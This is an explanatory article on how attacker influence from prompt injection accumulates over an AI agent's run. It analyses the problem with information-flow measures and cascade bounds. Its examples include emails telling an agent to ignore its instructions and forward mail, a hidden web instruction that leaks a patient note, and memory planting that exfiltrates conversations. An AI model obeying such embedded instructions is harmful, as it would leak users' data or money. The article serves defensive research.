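# How attacker influence adds up over the steps of an AI agent's run

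## How an agent carries untrusted text from one step to the next

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses its answers to decide what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text to a person, an agent also has tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or move money. Much of what these tools return comes from strangers, who can write text that changes what the agent does. During a long run, the agent may call the model a hundred times, and each call can pass some of this influence on to the next. How the influence adds up depends on how the agent moves text between steps.

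### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The program keeps a conversation history, a list of messages each labelled with the role of whoever produced it. The messages include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's replies, and the results of tools. On every turn, the program joins the whole history into one long prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the program runs the tool, appends the result to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model.

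A *call* is one invocation of the model, and the *context* is the text the model receives in that call. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of calls, tool requests and tool results in a run.

The problem starts because all of an agent's inputs share one context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these inputs by how far the designer can trust them. Instructions from the developer and the user normally count as trusted. Tool results count as untrusted because the agent does not control their sources. Separators mark where one kind of text ends and the next begins, but the model still processes the whole context as one sequence, so it can treat text from a web page as if it came from the user.

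### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced *indirect prompt injection*, which exploits this. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker in a prompt injection was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead place instructions in data that the application was likely to retrieve. Email makes this especially easy because the attacker can send the text straight to the assistant that will read it. In a typical case from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of the emails contains a command for the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

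*Untrusted input* is any text that an attacker could have written, whether or not one did. It includes most emails and web pages and many tool results.

Ordinary computers partly prevent the equivalent problem. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run data from outside as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that a language model's context has no such marking. The paper adds that cleanly separating instructions from data would not be enough, because false data, such as a wrong account number on an invoice, can do harm when the model passes it to a tool, even if the model follows no instructions contained in it.

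*Influence* is how much the distribution of the agent's outputs or actions depends on the untrusted input. The definition uses a distribution because models sample their replies, so the same context can lead to different actions. Checking only whether the model followed the injected instruction is too narrow a test, because it can miss other kinds of influence.

### Three routes into later calls

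The simplest way for an agent to carry untrusted text forward is to keep it in context. In the basic loop the history only grows, so an email that a tool fetched before the third model call stays in the model's input for that call and every later one.

Many agents trim their histories, and untrusted text then reaches later steps through the model's own writing. For example, the program deletes an email but keeps the model's summary of it, or a plan the model wrote after reading it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces such flows in test scenarios built on real agent frameworks. In one scenario, a web page contains a hidden instruction for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, reworded in polished analyst's language. The agent summarises the page, then writes a memo that gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment. No exact string from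 the page remains, so a search for copied text finds nothing.

An attacker can also influence a run through the model's choices. In another of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, a poisoned search result contains a statement that all results must go to an outside address before any code runs, and the agent calls a different tool from the one its workflow required. If an attacker's email leads the agent to make a harmless-looking choice, such as opening one file rather than another, the attacker has still changed the course of the run, even if everything the agent reads afterwards is trustworthy.

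The last route is stored memory, the notes that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in another. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could outlive a session by copying itself into memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in the ChatGPT app for macOS. An untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. A trajectory therefore has to include any later runs that memory links to the first. The position paper *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) also argues that marks on sensitive data must persist across sessions.

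Deleting the attacker's text from the context therefore does not undo its effect. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observe in *GIF* that later actions may depend on attacker-controlled inputs that no longer appear in the immediate context.

### Noninterference and taint tracking

Computer security has had a theory of such dependence since the 1970s, under the name of information-flow control. Its strictest standard is *noninterference*: changing the untrusted input changes no trusted output. For a program that samples at random, the requirement applies to probabilities. Write $t$ for the trusted input, $u$ and $u'$ for any two untrusted inputs, and $Y$ for the trusted output. Then noninterference holds when

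$$\Pr[Y = y \mid t, u] = \Pr[Y = y \mid t, u'] \quad \text{for every } y.$$

An attacker who controls $u$ and nothing else then has no influence at all on $Y$.

Agents can meet a version of this standard. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and gives a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference, including agents that write and run their own code. Like most such theorems, this one does not cover what an observer could infer from whether a program finishes. A programmer can also override the guarantee by explicitly marking a piece of untrusted data as acceptable.

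Guarantees of this kind usually rely on *taint tracking*. The program labels every piece of data, in the simplest scheme as either "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything computed from several inputs takes the label of the least trusted one. Before a consequential action, such as sending an email to an outside address, the program checks the label and blocks the action if untrusted data contributed to it. In the project-summary example, the malicious email makes the whole context untrusted, so the program blocks all forwarding. The method's main attraction is that it works even if nobody recognises the email as an attack. An attacker can get past a filter for suspicious wording by using new phrasing, but rephrasing doesn't change the label, because the label records where the text came from.

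Taint tracking does not always guarantee noninterference, sometimes by design. For confidential data, Costa and colleagues prove only that their tracker stops direct flows, so an observer could still infer something about the data from which tools the agent called. They judge full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent to write anywhere public once it had read anything secret.

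### Why the labels soon mark everything

A tracker for conventional software can follow individual variables. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model, so the safe rule is to give each reply the least trusted label found anywhere in the context. Each reply then becomes part of the next context, so no later reply can get a more trusted label. *APPA* (2026), an information-flow system for agents, defines the trust level within a trajectory as the minimum over everything that has contributed to it, so one email from a stranger lowers the trust level for the rest of the run.

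Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, call this buildup of labels by its older name, label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it label explosion and notes that tracking labels is no longer useful once every piece of data carries every label.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how much a better system layout can help. They generated random tasks of 4 to 20 interdependent tool calls, 500 for each length, and divided the calls among five agents. One tool in each task introduced a high-sensitivity label, which spread whenever one agent passed context to another. The labels mark secrecy rather than distrust, but they spread by the same rule. As a proxy for lost usefulness, they measured the share of tool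 calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

In layouts where agents had to relay context through intermediaries, the avoidable share of affected calls grew with the length of the task. Direct connections between agents reduced it. Adding agents, or concentrating the sensitive tools in a few of them, lowered the total share of affected calls, but in relay layouts the avoidable share mostly grew. None of these measures stopped the spread, even in an ideal network with exactly the links the task required. The simulation used no language model and its tasks were synthetic, so the percentages should not be applied to real products, but the direction of the results is hard to dispute. An assistant that works alone in one growing context is worse off than any of the simulated networks, because it has no second context that could keep a clean label.

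A strict policy makes an inbox assistant nearly useless, because once the assistant has read the mail, it can't pay, send or book anything without a human's approval. Many legitimate requests require the agent's actions to depend on untrusted text, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the right actions depend on what the list contains.

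*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes a weaker version of noninterference, which only requires the agent's decision to stay the same when someone manipulates the untrusted data in ways irrelevant to the task. This is a sensible target, but for a to-do list or an invoice, most of the difficulty is deciding which changes are irrelevant.

Another approach is to measure how much the untrusted text affected the reply, which Siddiqui and colleagues partly do. Their method checks whether the model would assign its reply about the same probability without the less trusted documents. If the difference is within a set tolerance, the method drops those documents, generates the reply again from the rest, and gives it the more trusted label. The label is still yes-or-no, but it depends on that measured difference. The method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of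 cases on each of their datasets.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and proposes replacing hard labels with estimates of how much each input influences an output. These could come from estimating how much information the output carries about each input, or from removing or altering an input and measuring how the distribution of actions changes. Štorek and colleagues argue for measuring amounts because any token in a context may weakly affect any later one. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether the influence is large enough to matter than to hope for none.

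### From one call to a whole run

A leak that is harmless once may be harmful when repeated many times. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL, an agent design in which one model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while the program runs. When the interpreter blocks a step, the attempt ends, and whether it ended can depend on a secret. That leaks one bit, which most theories of information flow allow. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing tracks, so an adaptive attacker can repeat the attempt and extract the entire secret one bit at a time. In this example information flows from the secret to the attacker, but repetition raises the same worry about influence, which flows from the attacker to the agent's actions.

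To work out how influence adds up, we first need to describe a single step. We can treat it as a *channel*, a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. For one model call with the trusted part of the context held fixed, the table has a row for every text the attacker might supply, and each row lists the probabilities of the model's possible replies. Noninterference means that all the rows are identical. The attacker has some influence if any rows differ, and there are several ways to measure the difference.

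The most important comparison is between the agent's run and its *baseline run*, which is the same run with the attacker's text removed or replaced by a harmless placeholder. Cai and colleagues use this comparison to detect hijacked decisions. They replace the poisoned search result with neutral content and check whether the agent would still have made the suspicious tool call. A single rerun is weak evidence when the model samples its replies, so a bound on influence has to compare probabilities. Removing an email also changes how many emails the agent sees, so replacing it with a dull email of similar length keeps the rest of the run more similar.

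An *exposure* is one call in which a given piece of untrusted input is in the model's context. A *per-call budget* is an upper bound on the influence that untrusted input may have on one call. A *trajectory budget* is the corresponding bound for the whole trajectory. Users care about the trajectory budget because, if money leaves their account, it makes no difference to them which call caused it.

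Neither budget separates good influence from bad. A genuine invoice should influence a payment, but a tight budget weakens its effect along with the attacker's. Measuring influence also does not show that a decision was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a false item in memory can cause an action without justifying it.

### The inbox assistant

Suppose an assistant manages a user's email and can make payments. In one run it makes 100 calls. One of the emails is from an attacker, and the harmful event is a payment to that attacker. Suppose also that in the baseline run, the assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of making this payment by mistake, without any influence from the attacker's text. This figure was chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured.

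The designer can wire the assistant in two ways.

- **Wiring A.** One call reads the email. The program then drops the email's text, and the remaining 99 calls see at most what that call returned. Garby and colleagues' language has a construct for this, which copies the conversation, carries out a step in the copy, and discards the copy while keeping the returned value. The email has one exposure.
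- **Wiring B.** The email stays in the context for all 100 calls, as it would in the basic loop, and has 100 exposures. From the second call onward the model reads the email alongside its own earlier replies, which the email may already have shaped.

The model processes the attacker's text once in wiring A and a hundred times in wiring B, but taint tracking treats the two alike as soon as wiring A uses the returned value to decide on a payment. Because that value comes from an untrusted email, the decision is labeled untrusted and the program blocks it. Noninterference does not distinguish the two wirings either, since any dependence on the email violates it, however slight.

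Suppose the designer can guarantee a per-call budget, a known limit on how much the email can shift the model's behaviour in any single call. How far above one in a million can the probability of the payment rise in wiring A and in wiring B? The 99 extra exposures might add almost no risk, multiply the risk by about a hundred, or make the guarantee worthless.

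## Measuring the attacker's influence on a single model call

In the inbox example, we only care whether the assistant pays the attacker, so we can simplify the channel for one call to two outputs, "pay" and "don't pay". Each row of the table then needs only one number, the probability of "pay" when the model reads that row's email. The choice of measure matters because the same channel can look nearly harmless on one and disastrous on another.

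### Contamination

Information theory counts, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, use it to define *contamination*: the information that someone who sees the trusted inputs and outputs learns about the untrusted inputs. They adapted an older measure of leaks, which counts how much a program's public outputs reveal about its secret inputs. Write $U$ for the untrusted input, $T$ for the trusted input and $Y$ for the trusted output. The expected contamination is the conditional mutual information

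$$I(U;Y\mid T)=\sum_{t,u,y} p(t,u,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid t,u)}{p(y\mid t)}.$$

The fraction compares the probability of an output given one particular untrusted input with its average probability over everything the attacker might have sent. If the attacker's text never changes the output probabilities, the fraction is always 1 and the contamination is zero.

Their smallest example is a program with one trusted bit and one untrusted bit, both chosen at random. It outputs their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the trusted bit is 1 and the untrusted bit is 0, so the output is 1. Given the trusted bit, the untrusted bit had probability 1/2 of being 0 and the output had probability 1/2 of being 1. The two together also had probability 1/2, because the first fixes the second. The contamination in this single execution is therefore

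$$\log_2\frac{1/2}{(1/2)(1/2)}=\log_2 2=1\text{ bit}.$$

Every other possible combination gives the same answer, so the average is 1 bit too.

Conditioning on the trusted input matters here. The output alone reveals nothing about the untrusted bit, since it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the attacker picks, yet an attacker who knows the trusted bit can set the output at will. Chothia and colleagues describe the opposite mistake in *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*. If the untrusted input happens to be a copy of the trusted input, and the program outputs the trusted input, the output matches the untrusted input perfectly even though the attacker had no effect. Conditioning on the trusted input gives the correct measurement in both cases, 1 bit in the first and zero in the second.

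Contamination is a poor guide to harm because it counts untrusted information in the output whether or not anyone acts on it. A faithful summary of the attacker's email could carry hundreds of bits of contamination and do no damage. Clarkson and Schneider intentionally defined contamination this way, so a program that outputs a trusted value alongside an untrusted one is contaminated even if the reader ignores the untrusted one. They measure the loss of correct information separately, as suppression, which occurs when an attacker's noise garbles a trusted message, for example.

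### Capacity and the danger of a single bit

Contamination also depends on how often the attacker sends each possible text, which the defender doesn't know. *Capacity* removes this dependence by taking the worst case. For a fixed trusted context $t$,

$$C=\max_{p(u)} I(U;Y\mid T=t).$$

The information revealed under a particular input distribution can be far below the capacity. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check with two outputs, "correct" and "incorrect". If the password is a random 64-bit string, one check reveals about $3.5\times10^{-18}$ bits. If the inputs are distributed so that both outputs are equally likely, it reveals 1 bit, which is the capacity. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that pays whenever an email contains one particular 64-bit code. An attacker who knows the code controls the payment, even though random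 emails have almost no influence on it.

The attacker picks the input distribution, so the defender should not assume one. *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) therefore uses capacity as its measure for integrity. For a deterministic program, capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker can produce. A capacity of 3 bits, for example, means the attacker can choose among eight outputs.

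Researchers measured an attacker's capacity to influence compiled programs, including network servers that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked. Taint tracking raised an alarm whenever network data affected where a program jumped next. Real attacks do this, but so does ordinary code that uses a received value to select one of a few routines. The measured capacity distinguished real attacks from false alarms, because an attacker who controls a jump address can choose from far more destinations.

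Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, object that such a count treats all outcomes as equally dangerous. They give the example of a program that copies a message into a 256-byte buffer and has two bugs. One bug lets the attacker set the copy length to any of 40 values just below $2^{64}$, all of which crash the program. The other lets the attacker choose any length from 257 to 296, also 40 values, and so overwrite up to 40 bytes of neighbouring memory with chosen data, which can be enough to take over the program. Both bugs give the attacker $\log_2 40\approx5.3$ bits. Lacombe and Bardin propose weighting each value by the threat it poses, which ranks the bugs correctly but requires someone to decide the weights.

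The objection is more serious for agents, because one bit of influence can decide whether an agent takes an action. Suppose a call returns only "pay" or "don't pay", and the attacker's email determines which. The channel has a capacity of only 1 bit, but the attacker can use it to make an otherwise impossible payment certain. A model that always picks its most probable next word is deterministic, so if any email changes its reply, the call has a capacity of at least 1 bit. Smaller nonzero capacities are possible only when the model samples its replies.

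### Min-capacity

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide rare but large effects. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Geoffrey Smith, in which two programs each receive a random 64-bit number. The first program reveals the whole number if it is divisible by eight and nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But an observer of the first program can guess the number correctly at least one time in eight, compared with one time in $2^{55}$ for an observer of the second.

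*Min-capacity* measures the improvement in guessing directly. For the call's channel, with the trusted context fixed, it equals

$$M=\log_2\sum_y \max_u\,p(y\mid u).$$

The min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over the model's possible replies, where each reply contributes the highest probability that any attacker text could give it. The sum is 1 if the attacker's text makes no difference and equals the number of replies if the attacker can force each of them. Suppose the attacker can send one of two emails, and the model pays with probability 44% after one and 56% after the other. The highest probability of "pay" is 0.56, and the highest probability of "don't pay" is $1-0.44=0.56$. The sum is 1.12, so the min-capacity is $\log_2 1.12\approx0.16$ bits.

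Issa and colleagues, who call min-capacity "maximal leakage", show that when it is $M$ bits, seeing the output multiplies an observer's chance of guessing any discrete fact about the input by at most $2^M$. The "miracle theorem", described in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), extends this to observers with other goals by showing that min-capacity bounds the capacity under any way of scoring their guesses. Min-capacity is also never smaller than ordinary capacity, so limiting it to 0.01 bits is a stronger guarantee than limiting ordinary capacity to 0.01 bits.

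These results concern an observer who guesses the input. An agent's designer worries about an attacker who steers the output, and applying the results to that attacker requires a measure of how much the probability of an outcome can change.

### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

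$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_S |P(S)-Q(S)|=\tfrac12\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

The total variation between the emails that lead to payment with probabilities 44% and 56% is 0.12. Total variation is the measure here most directly connected to harm. If it is at most 0.12 between a call with the attacker's email and the baseline call, the attacker's email can raise the probability of any event, harmful or not, by at most 12 percentage points.

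*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a version of this measure restricted to one harmful event. It compares how often a model commits a specified violation when its context contains an attacker's text with how often it does so when the context contains a harmless control. In one test, a tool's output contained an instruction to use another tool that the user's policy forbade. With no defence, two small Qwen3 models named the forbidden action in 15 of 16 attacked runs and in none of the control runs, a difference of 0.938. Marking the tool output as data with delimiters reduced the difference to 0.688, and deleting the forbidden tool's name before the model call reduced it to zero.

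The models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the result does not indicate how a current commercial agent would behave. The result also depends on the attack. In another test, an instruction at the end of a document had no measured effect on the same undefended models. Someone might write a better attack, so a measured difference is only a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve.

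A bound on capacity gives a bound on total variation. Suppose the attacker chooses between two texts with equal probability, and these texts lead to output distributions $P$ and $Q$. Let $R=(P+Q)/2$ be their average. The mutual information between the choice and the output is

$$I=\tfrac12 D(P\|R)+\tfrac12 D(Q\|R),$$

where $D(P\|R)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{R(y)}$ is the relative entropy in bits. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that $D(P\|R)\ge\frac{2}{\ln 2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,R)^2$. Since $R$ lies halfway between $P$ and $Q$, its distance from each is $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)/2$. Substituting this into both terms gives

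$$I\ge\frac{2}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2}{4}=\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2}{2\ln 2}.$$

The capacity $C$ is at least as large as $I$, because it is the maximum over all ways of choosing the text. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot C}.$$

The square root makes this a weak guarantee when $C$ is small. With a capacity of only 0.01 bits, the probability of a harmful event could still rise by about 12 percentage points, since $\sqrt{2\times0.693\times0.01}\approx0.118$. The channel with 44% and 56% comes very close to this limit, so the weakness does not come from a loose proof.

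An increase of 12 percentage points at this capacity requires a baseline near one half. The inbox assistant's baseline is one in a million, and for such rare events we can calculate the capacity of the two-output channel exactly. At 0.01 bits, the attacker's email could raise the probability of payment to about 1.9%, which is a much smaller increase than 12 points but about 19,000 times the baseline.

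Min-capacity gives a tighter bound. For any two rows $P$ and $Q$ of the channel, adding up the larger of $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ over all replies gives exactly $1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The sum in the definition of min-capacity takes the maximum over every row, so it can't be smaller, and

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le2^M-1.$$

For 0.01 bits this allows an increase of 0.7 percentage points. The payment could still become about 7,000 times likelier.

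### The probability ratio of differential privacy

Because the harmful event is rare, a designer would prefer to limit how many times likelier it can become. *Differential privacy* does this. Its inventors designed it for databases, where it prevents anyone who sees a published statistic from telling with confidence whether a particular person's record was included. For a model call, the corresponding condition is that for every two untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$ and every set $S$ of replies,

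$$\Pr[Y\in S\mid t,u]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y\in S\mid t,u']+\delta.$$

With $\delta=0$, the attacker's text can multiply the probability of any event by at most $e^\varepsilon$. The probability of the one-in-a-million payment can rise to about 1.1 in a million if $\varepsilon=0.1$, and to two in a million if $\varepsilon=\ln2\approx0.69$.

The second parameter, $\delta$, allows a fixed addition to the probability, and for rare events it can matter more than $\varepsilon$. Even if $\varepsilon$ is zero, a $\delta$ of one in 100,000 lets the probability of the payment rise from one in a million to eleven in a million. To be useful here, $\delta$ has to be well below the baseline probability of the harm. When $\varepsilon=0$, the condition bounds the total variation distance by $\delta$.

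A ratio bound also limits the other measures. If $\delta=0$, no text can give any reply more than $e^\varepsilon$ times its baseline probability. The baseline probabilities add up to 1, so the sum in the definition of min-capacity is at most $e^\varepsilon$, and the min-capacity is at most $\varepsilon/\ln2$ bits. The reverse does not hold, as these four channels show. Each has two rows, one for the baseline and one for the attacker's email.

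| Probability of payment, baseline → attacker's email | Capacity (bits) | Min-capacity (bits) | Total variation | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| 44% → 56% | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 1 in a million → 1.9% | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 19,000 |
| 1 in a million → 2 in a million | 0.00000012 | 0.0000014 | 0.000001 | 2 |

The second and third channels have the same capacity, yet their ratios differ by a factor of about 15,000. The ratio can also mislead. It is smaller in the second channel than in the fourth, although the second adds 12 percentage points to the attacker's chances. A bound on the ratio protects well against events that would be rare without the attacker, but poorly against nudges to an even choice, such as which of two similar job applicants to shortlist.

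Ratios are also harder to measure by sampling. Zero violations in 16 control runs can't distinguish an impossible event from a one-in-a-million event, so Alpay and Alpay's counts yield a difference but no meaningful ratio. Access to the model's own probabilities solves part of this problem. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, take the action $Y$ that an agent has proposed in context $C_t$ and calculate

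$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C_t)-\log P(Y\mid C_t\setminus X),$$

where $C_t\setminus X$ is the context without a piece of text $X$. This is the logarithm of a probability ratio like the one that $\varepsilon$ limits. Their system, which estimates these probabilities with a smaller model to save time, divides the result by the length of the action in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A small score can therefore conceal a large ratio. A score of 0.1 per token over a 50-token action adds up to 5, which means that the text made the action $e^5\approx148$ times likelier.

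Kim and colleagues' score covers only the text that was present and the action the agent proposed. Differential privacy requires the bound to hold for every text the attacker could have written and every possible reply. Testing cannot establish that for a language model, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to build it into how the call produces its reply.

### What a ratio bound costs

A tight ratio bound forces the model to behave nearly the same with and without a document, even when the task is to use that document. Suppose the user asks for the eight-digit account number on an invoice. There are 100 million possible numbers, so a model that has not read the invoice must give at least one of them a probability of at most one in 100 million. If the invoice contains that number, the model can return it 90% of the time only if $e^\varepsilon$ is at least 90 million, so $\varepsilon\ge18.3$.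 But an $\varepsilon$ of 13.8 already allows a document to raise the probability of a malicious payment from one in a million to 1. Any bound loose enough to let the model report the account number is therefore too loose to prevent that payment. Raising $\delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because $\delta$ would have to be close to 0.9.

Narrow questions give the attacker much less influence. If the model only has to say whether an email asks for a meeting, and is right 90% of the time for either kind of email, the largest ratio is $0.9/0.1=9$ and $\varepsilon\approx2.2$. At that $\varepsilon$, an event with a baseline probability of one in a million stays below ten in a million. This holds only if the harm is a rare event in that call. If the surrounding program makes a payment whenever the answer is "yes", the harmful event is a "yes" answer, which is not rare.

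Privacy research has run into the same conflict. Some systems add random changes to a prompt before sending it to a model, so that nobody can be sure what the user wrote. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that such a system may replace the name of a medication with that of a similar drug. The replacement helps hide the patient's prescription, but it ruins the answer to a question about dosage.

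One way to limit interference with legitimate tasks is to bound untrusted text's influence more tightly on the decision to act than on the content of the action. Kim and colleagues found some support for this on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. In runs without an attack, the user's request contributed more than any untrusted text to the choice of sensitive actions such as sending or writing. For example, a user who says "pay this invoice" has already supplied most of the reason to pay, but the account number still has to come from the invoice.

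Alpay and Alpay's definition instead exempts permitted influence. It compares the attacker's text only with harmless texts that have the same permitted content, such as the facts in a document the user asked the agent to summarise, so the effects of that content don't count against the agent. This works when the permitted content can't do harm by itself. On an invoice, however, the account number is permitted content, and a forger can write in their own.

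## Adding up influence in quantitative information flow

A bound on one call is useful only if we can combine it with the bounds on the other calls in the run. *Quantitative information flow*, the branch of security research that produced contamination and min-capacity, has rules for doing this. The right rule depends on whether a call reads the attacker's email, another call's reply, or both.

### The chain rule

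Suppose an agent calls the model twice and gets the replies $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and the attacker's text $U$ may affect both. To keep the formulas short, assume throughout that the trusted input is fixed. The ratio that defines contamination then splits into one factor per call:

$$\frac{p(y_1,y_2\mid u)}{p(y_1,y_2)}=\frac{p(y_1\mid u)}{p(y_1)}\cdot\frac{p(y_2\mid u,y_1)}{p(y_2\mid y_1)}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging gives the *chain rule*:

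$$I(U;Y_1,Y_2)=I(U;Y_1)+I(U;Y_2\mid Y_1).$$

This is an equality, and it extends to any number of calls. The second term measures only what the second reply reveals to someone who has already seen the first.

Clarkson and Schneider show why that condition is needed with a program that outputs the bitwise AND of an untrusted number and a trusted number. The output shows the untrusted bits wherever the trusted number has a 1, and zeros everywhere else. The user runs the program twice on the same untrusted number. In the first run, only the last bit of the trusted number is 1, so the output reveals one untrusted bit. In the second, the last two bits are 1, so the output reveals two. The sum is 3 bits, but the user has learned only 2, because the second run repeats the bit from the first. To get the right total, Clarkson and Schneider update the probabilities of the untrusted number after each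 run, so the second run adds only 1 bit.

An agent that asks overlapping questions about an email behaves the same way. If it asks in one call whether the email proposes a meeting, and in the next whether the email proposes a meeting this week, the second answer partly repeats the first.

The simple sum was too high for that program, but it can also be too low. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives an example. A system receives one input bit, outputs a random bit, and then outputs the XOR of the input and that random bit. Each output alone is a fair coin flip whatever the input was, so each carries 0 bits about it. Together they reveal the input exactly, which is 1 bit. A language model could similarly pick a random reference code in one reply, then repeat or change it in a later reply depending on the email. A tester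 who compared each reply separately with the baseline run would find no influence in either. To get a valid per-call measurement, the tester therefore has to hold the earlier replies fixed.

Clarkson and Schneider suggest that a monitor could use their measure for single runs to limit contamination while a program runs. For an agent, the monitor would add the logarithm of each call's ratio to a running total and stop the run when the total reached a limit. By the factorisation above, that total is the logarithm of the ratio for all the replies so far. But the defender can't calculate these ratios without knowing how likely each of the attacker's possible texts was. Their formula also assumes that the attacker picks the untrusted input once, at the start. This is true of an attacker who sends a single email, but not of one who writes again after seeing what the agent did.

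### Cascades

In a cascade, the only part of the second call's input that depends on the attacker is the first call's reply. If we write each channel as a matrix, multiplying the two gives the matrix for the whole cascade, as *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) describes. We write $U\to Y\to Z$ for the email, the first reply and the second reply.

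The *data-processing inequality* states that

$$I(U;Z)\le\min\{I(U;Y),\,I(Y;Z)\}.$$

The proof uses the chain rule twice. The information that $Y$ and $Z$ together carry about $U$ is $I(U;Y)+I(U;Z\mid Y)$. The second term is zero, since $Z$ depends on $U$ only through $Y$. The total also equals $I(U;Z)+I(U;Y\mid Z)$, where the last term can't be negative. So $I(U;Z)\le I(U;Y)$, and the same argument with $U$ and $Z$ swapped gives $I(U;Z)\le I(Y;Z)$.

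The total influence through a cascade is therefore at most the smallest amount that any one link carries, no matter how many relays there are.

Min-entropy leakage behaves slightly differently. For a given distribution of inputs, a channel's *min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises an observer's chance of guessing the input in one try. Min-capacity is the maximum of this leakage over all input distributions. Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*, proved that a cascade leaks at most as much as its first link, and that no comparable bound holds for the second link.

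This example shows how the second bound fails. An attacker sends email A or email B with equal probability. The first call reads the email and labels it "routine" or "urgent". It always labels A "routine" and labels B "urgent" 40% of the time. The second call receives only the label. It always raises an alert if the label is "urgent" and raises one 30% of the time if the label is "routine".

Overall, 80% of labels are "routine", and "routine" is the best guess whether or not there was an alert. Seeing the alert therefore does not improve an observer's guess about the label, and the second link's min-entropy leakage is zero. But email A leads to an alert 30% of the time and email B does so 58% of the time, so seeing whether there was an alert raises the observer's chance of correctly guessing which email arrived from 50% to 64%. The min-entropy leakage of the whole cascade is therefore about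 0.36 bits.

Taking the worst case over inputs removes the problem. Espinoza and Smith also proved that the min-capacity of a cascade is at most the min-capacity of *either* link. To see why, start from the sum that defines it:

$$\sum_z\max_u\sum_y p(y\mid u)\,p(z\mid y).$$

The inner sum is a weighted average of $p(z\mid y)$ over the first replies, so it is at most $\max_y p(z\mid y)$, which gives the second link's min-capacity as an upper bound. The first link's min-capacity is also an upper bound, because moving the maximum inside the inner sum cannot decrease the result, and summing over $z$ then leaves $\sum_y\max_u p(y\mid u)$. In the alert example, the links have min-capacities of about 0.49 and 0.77 bits, both above 0.36.

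Espinoza Becerra (2014) proved in *Foundations of quantitative information flow* that the bound set by the first link holds for every input distribution and for each of the standard leakage measures. A designer who limits the first call that reads an email therefore doesn't need to worry about how later calls process its reply, as long as the email can affect them only through that reply. If leakage is measured by capacity or min-capacity, the limiting step can come anywhere in the cascade, so one step that passes on only "yes" or "no" limits the whole chain to 1 bit.

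### How much each relay loses

The data-processing inequality shows only that influence can't grow along a cascade, while *contraction* describes how fast it shrinks. Let $r$ be the largest total variation distance between any two rows of a relay's table. If the attacker's email and the baseline lead to distributions over the relay's incoming text that are distance $d$ apart, then the resulting distributions over its output are at most $r\cdot d$ apart.

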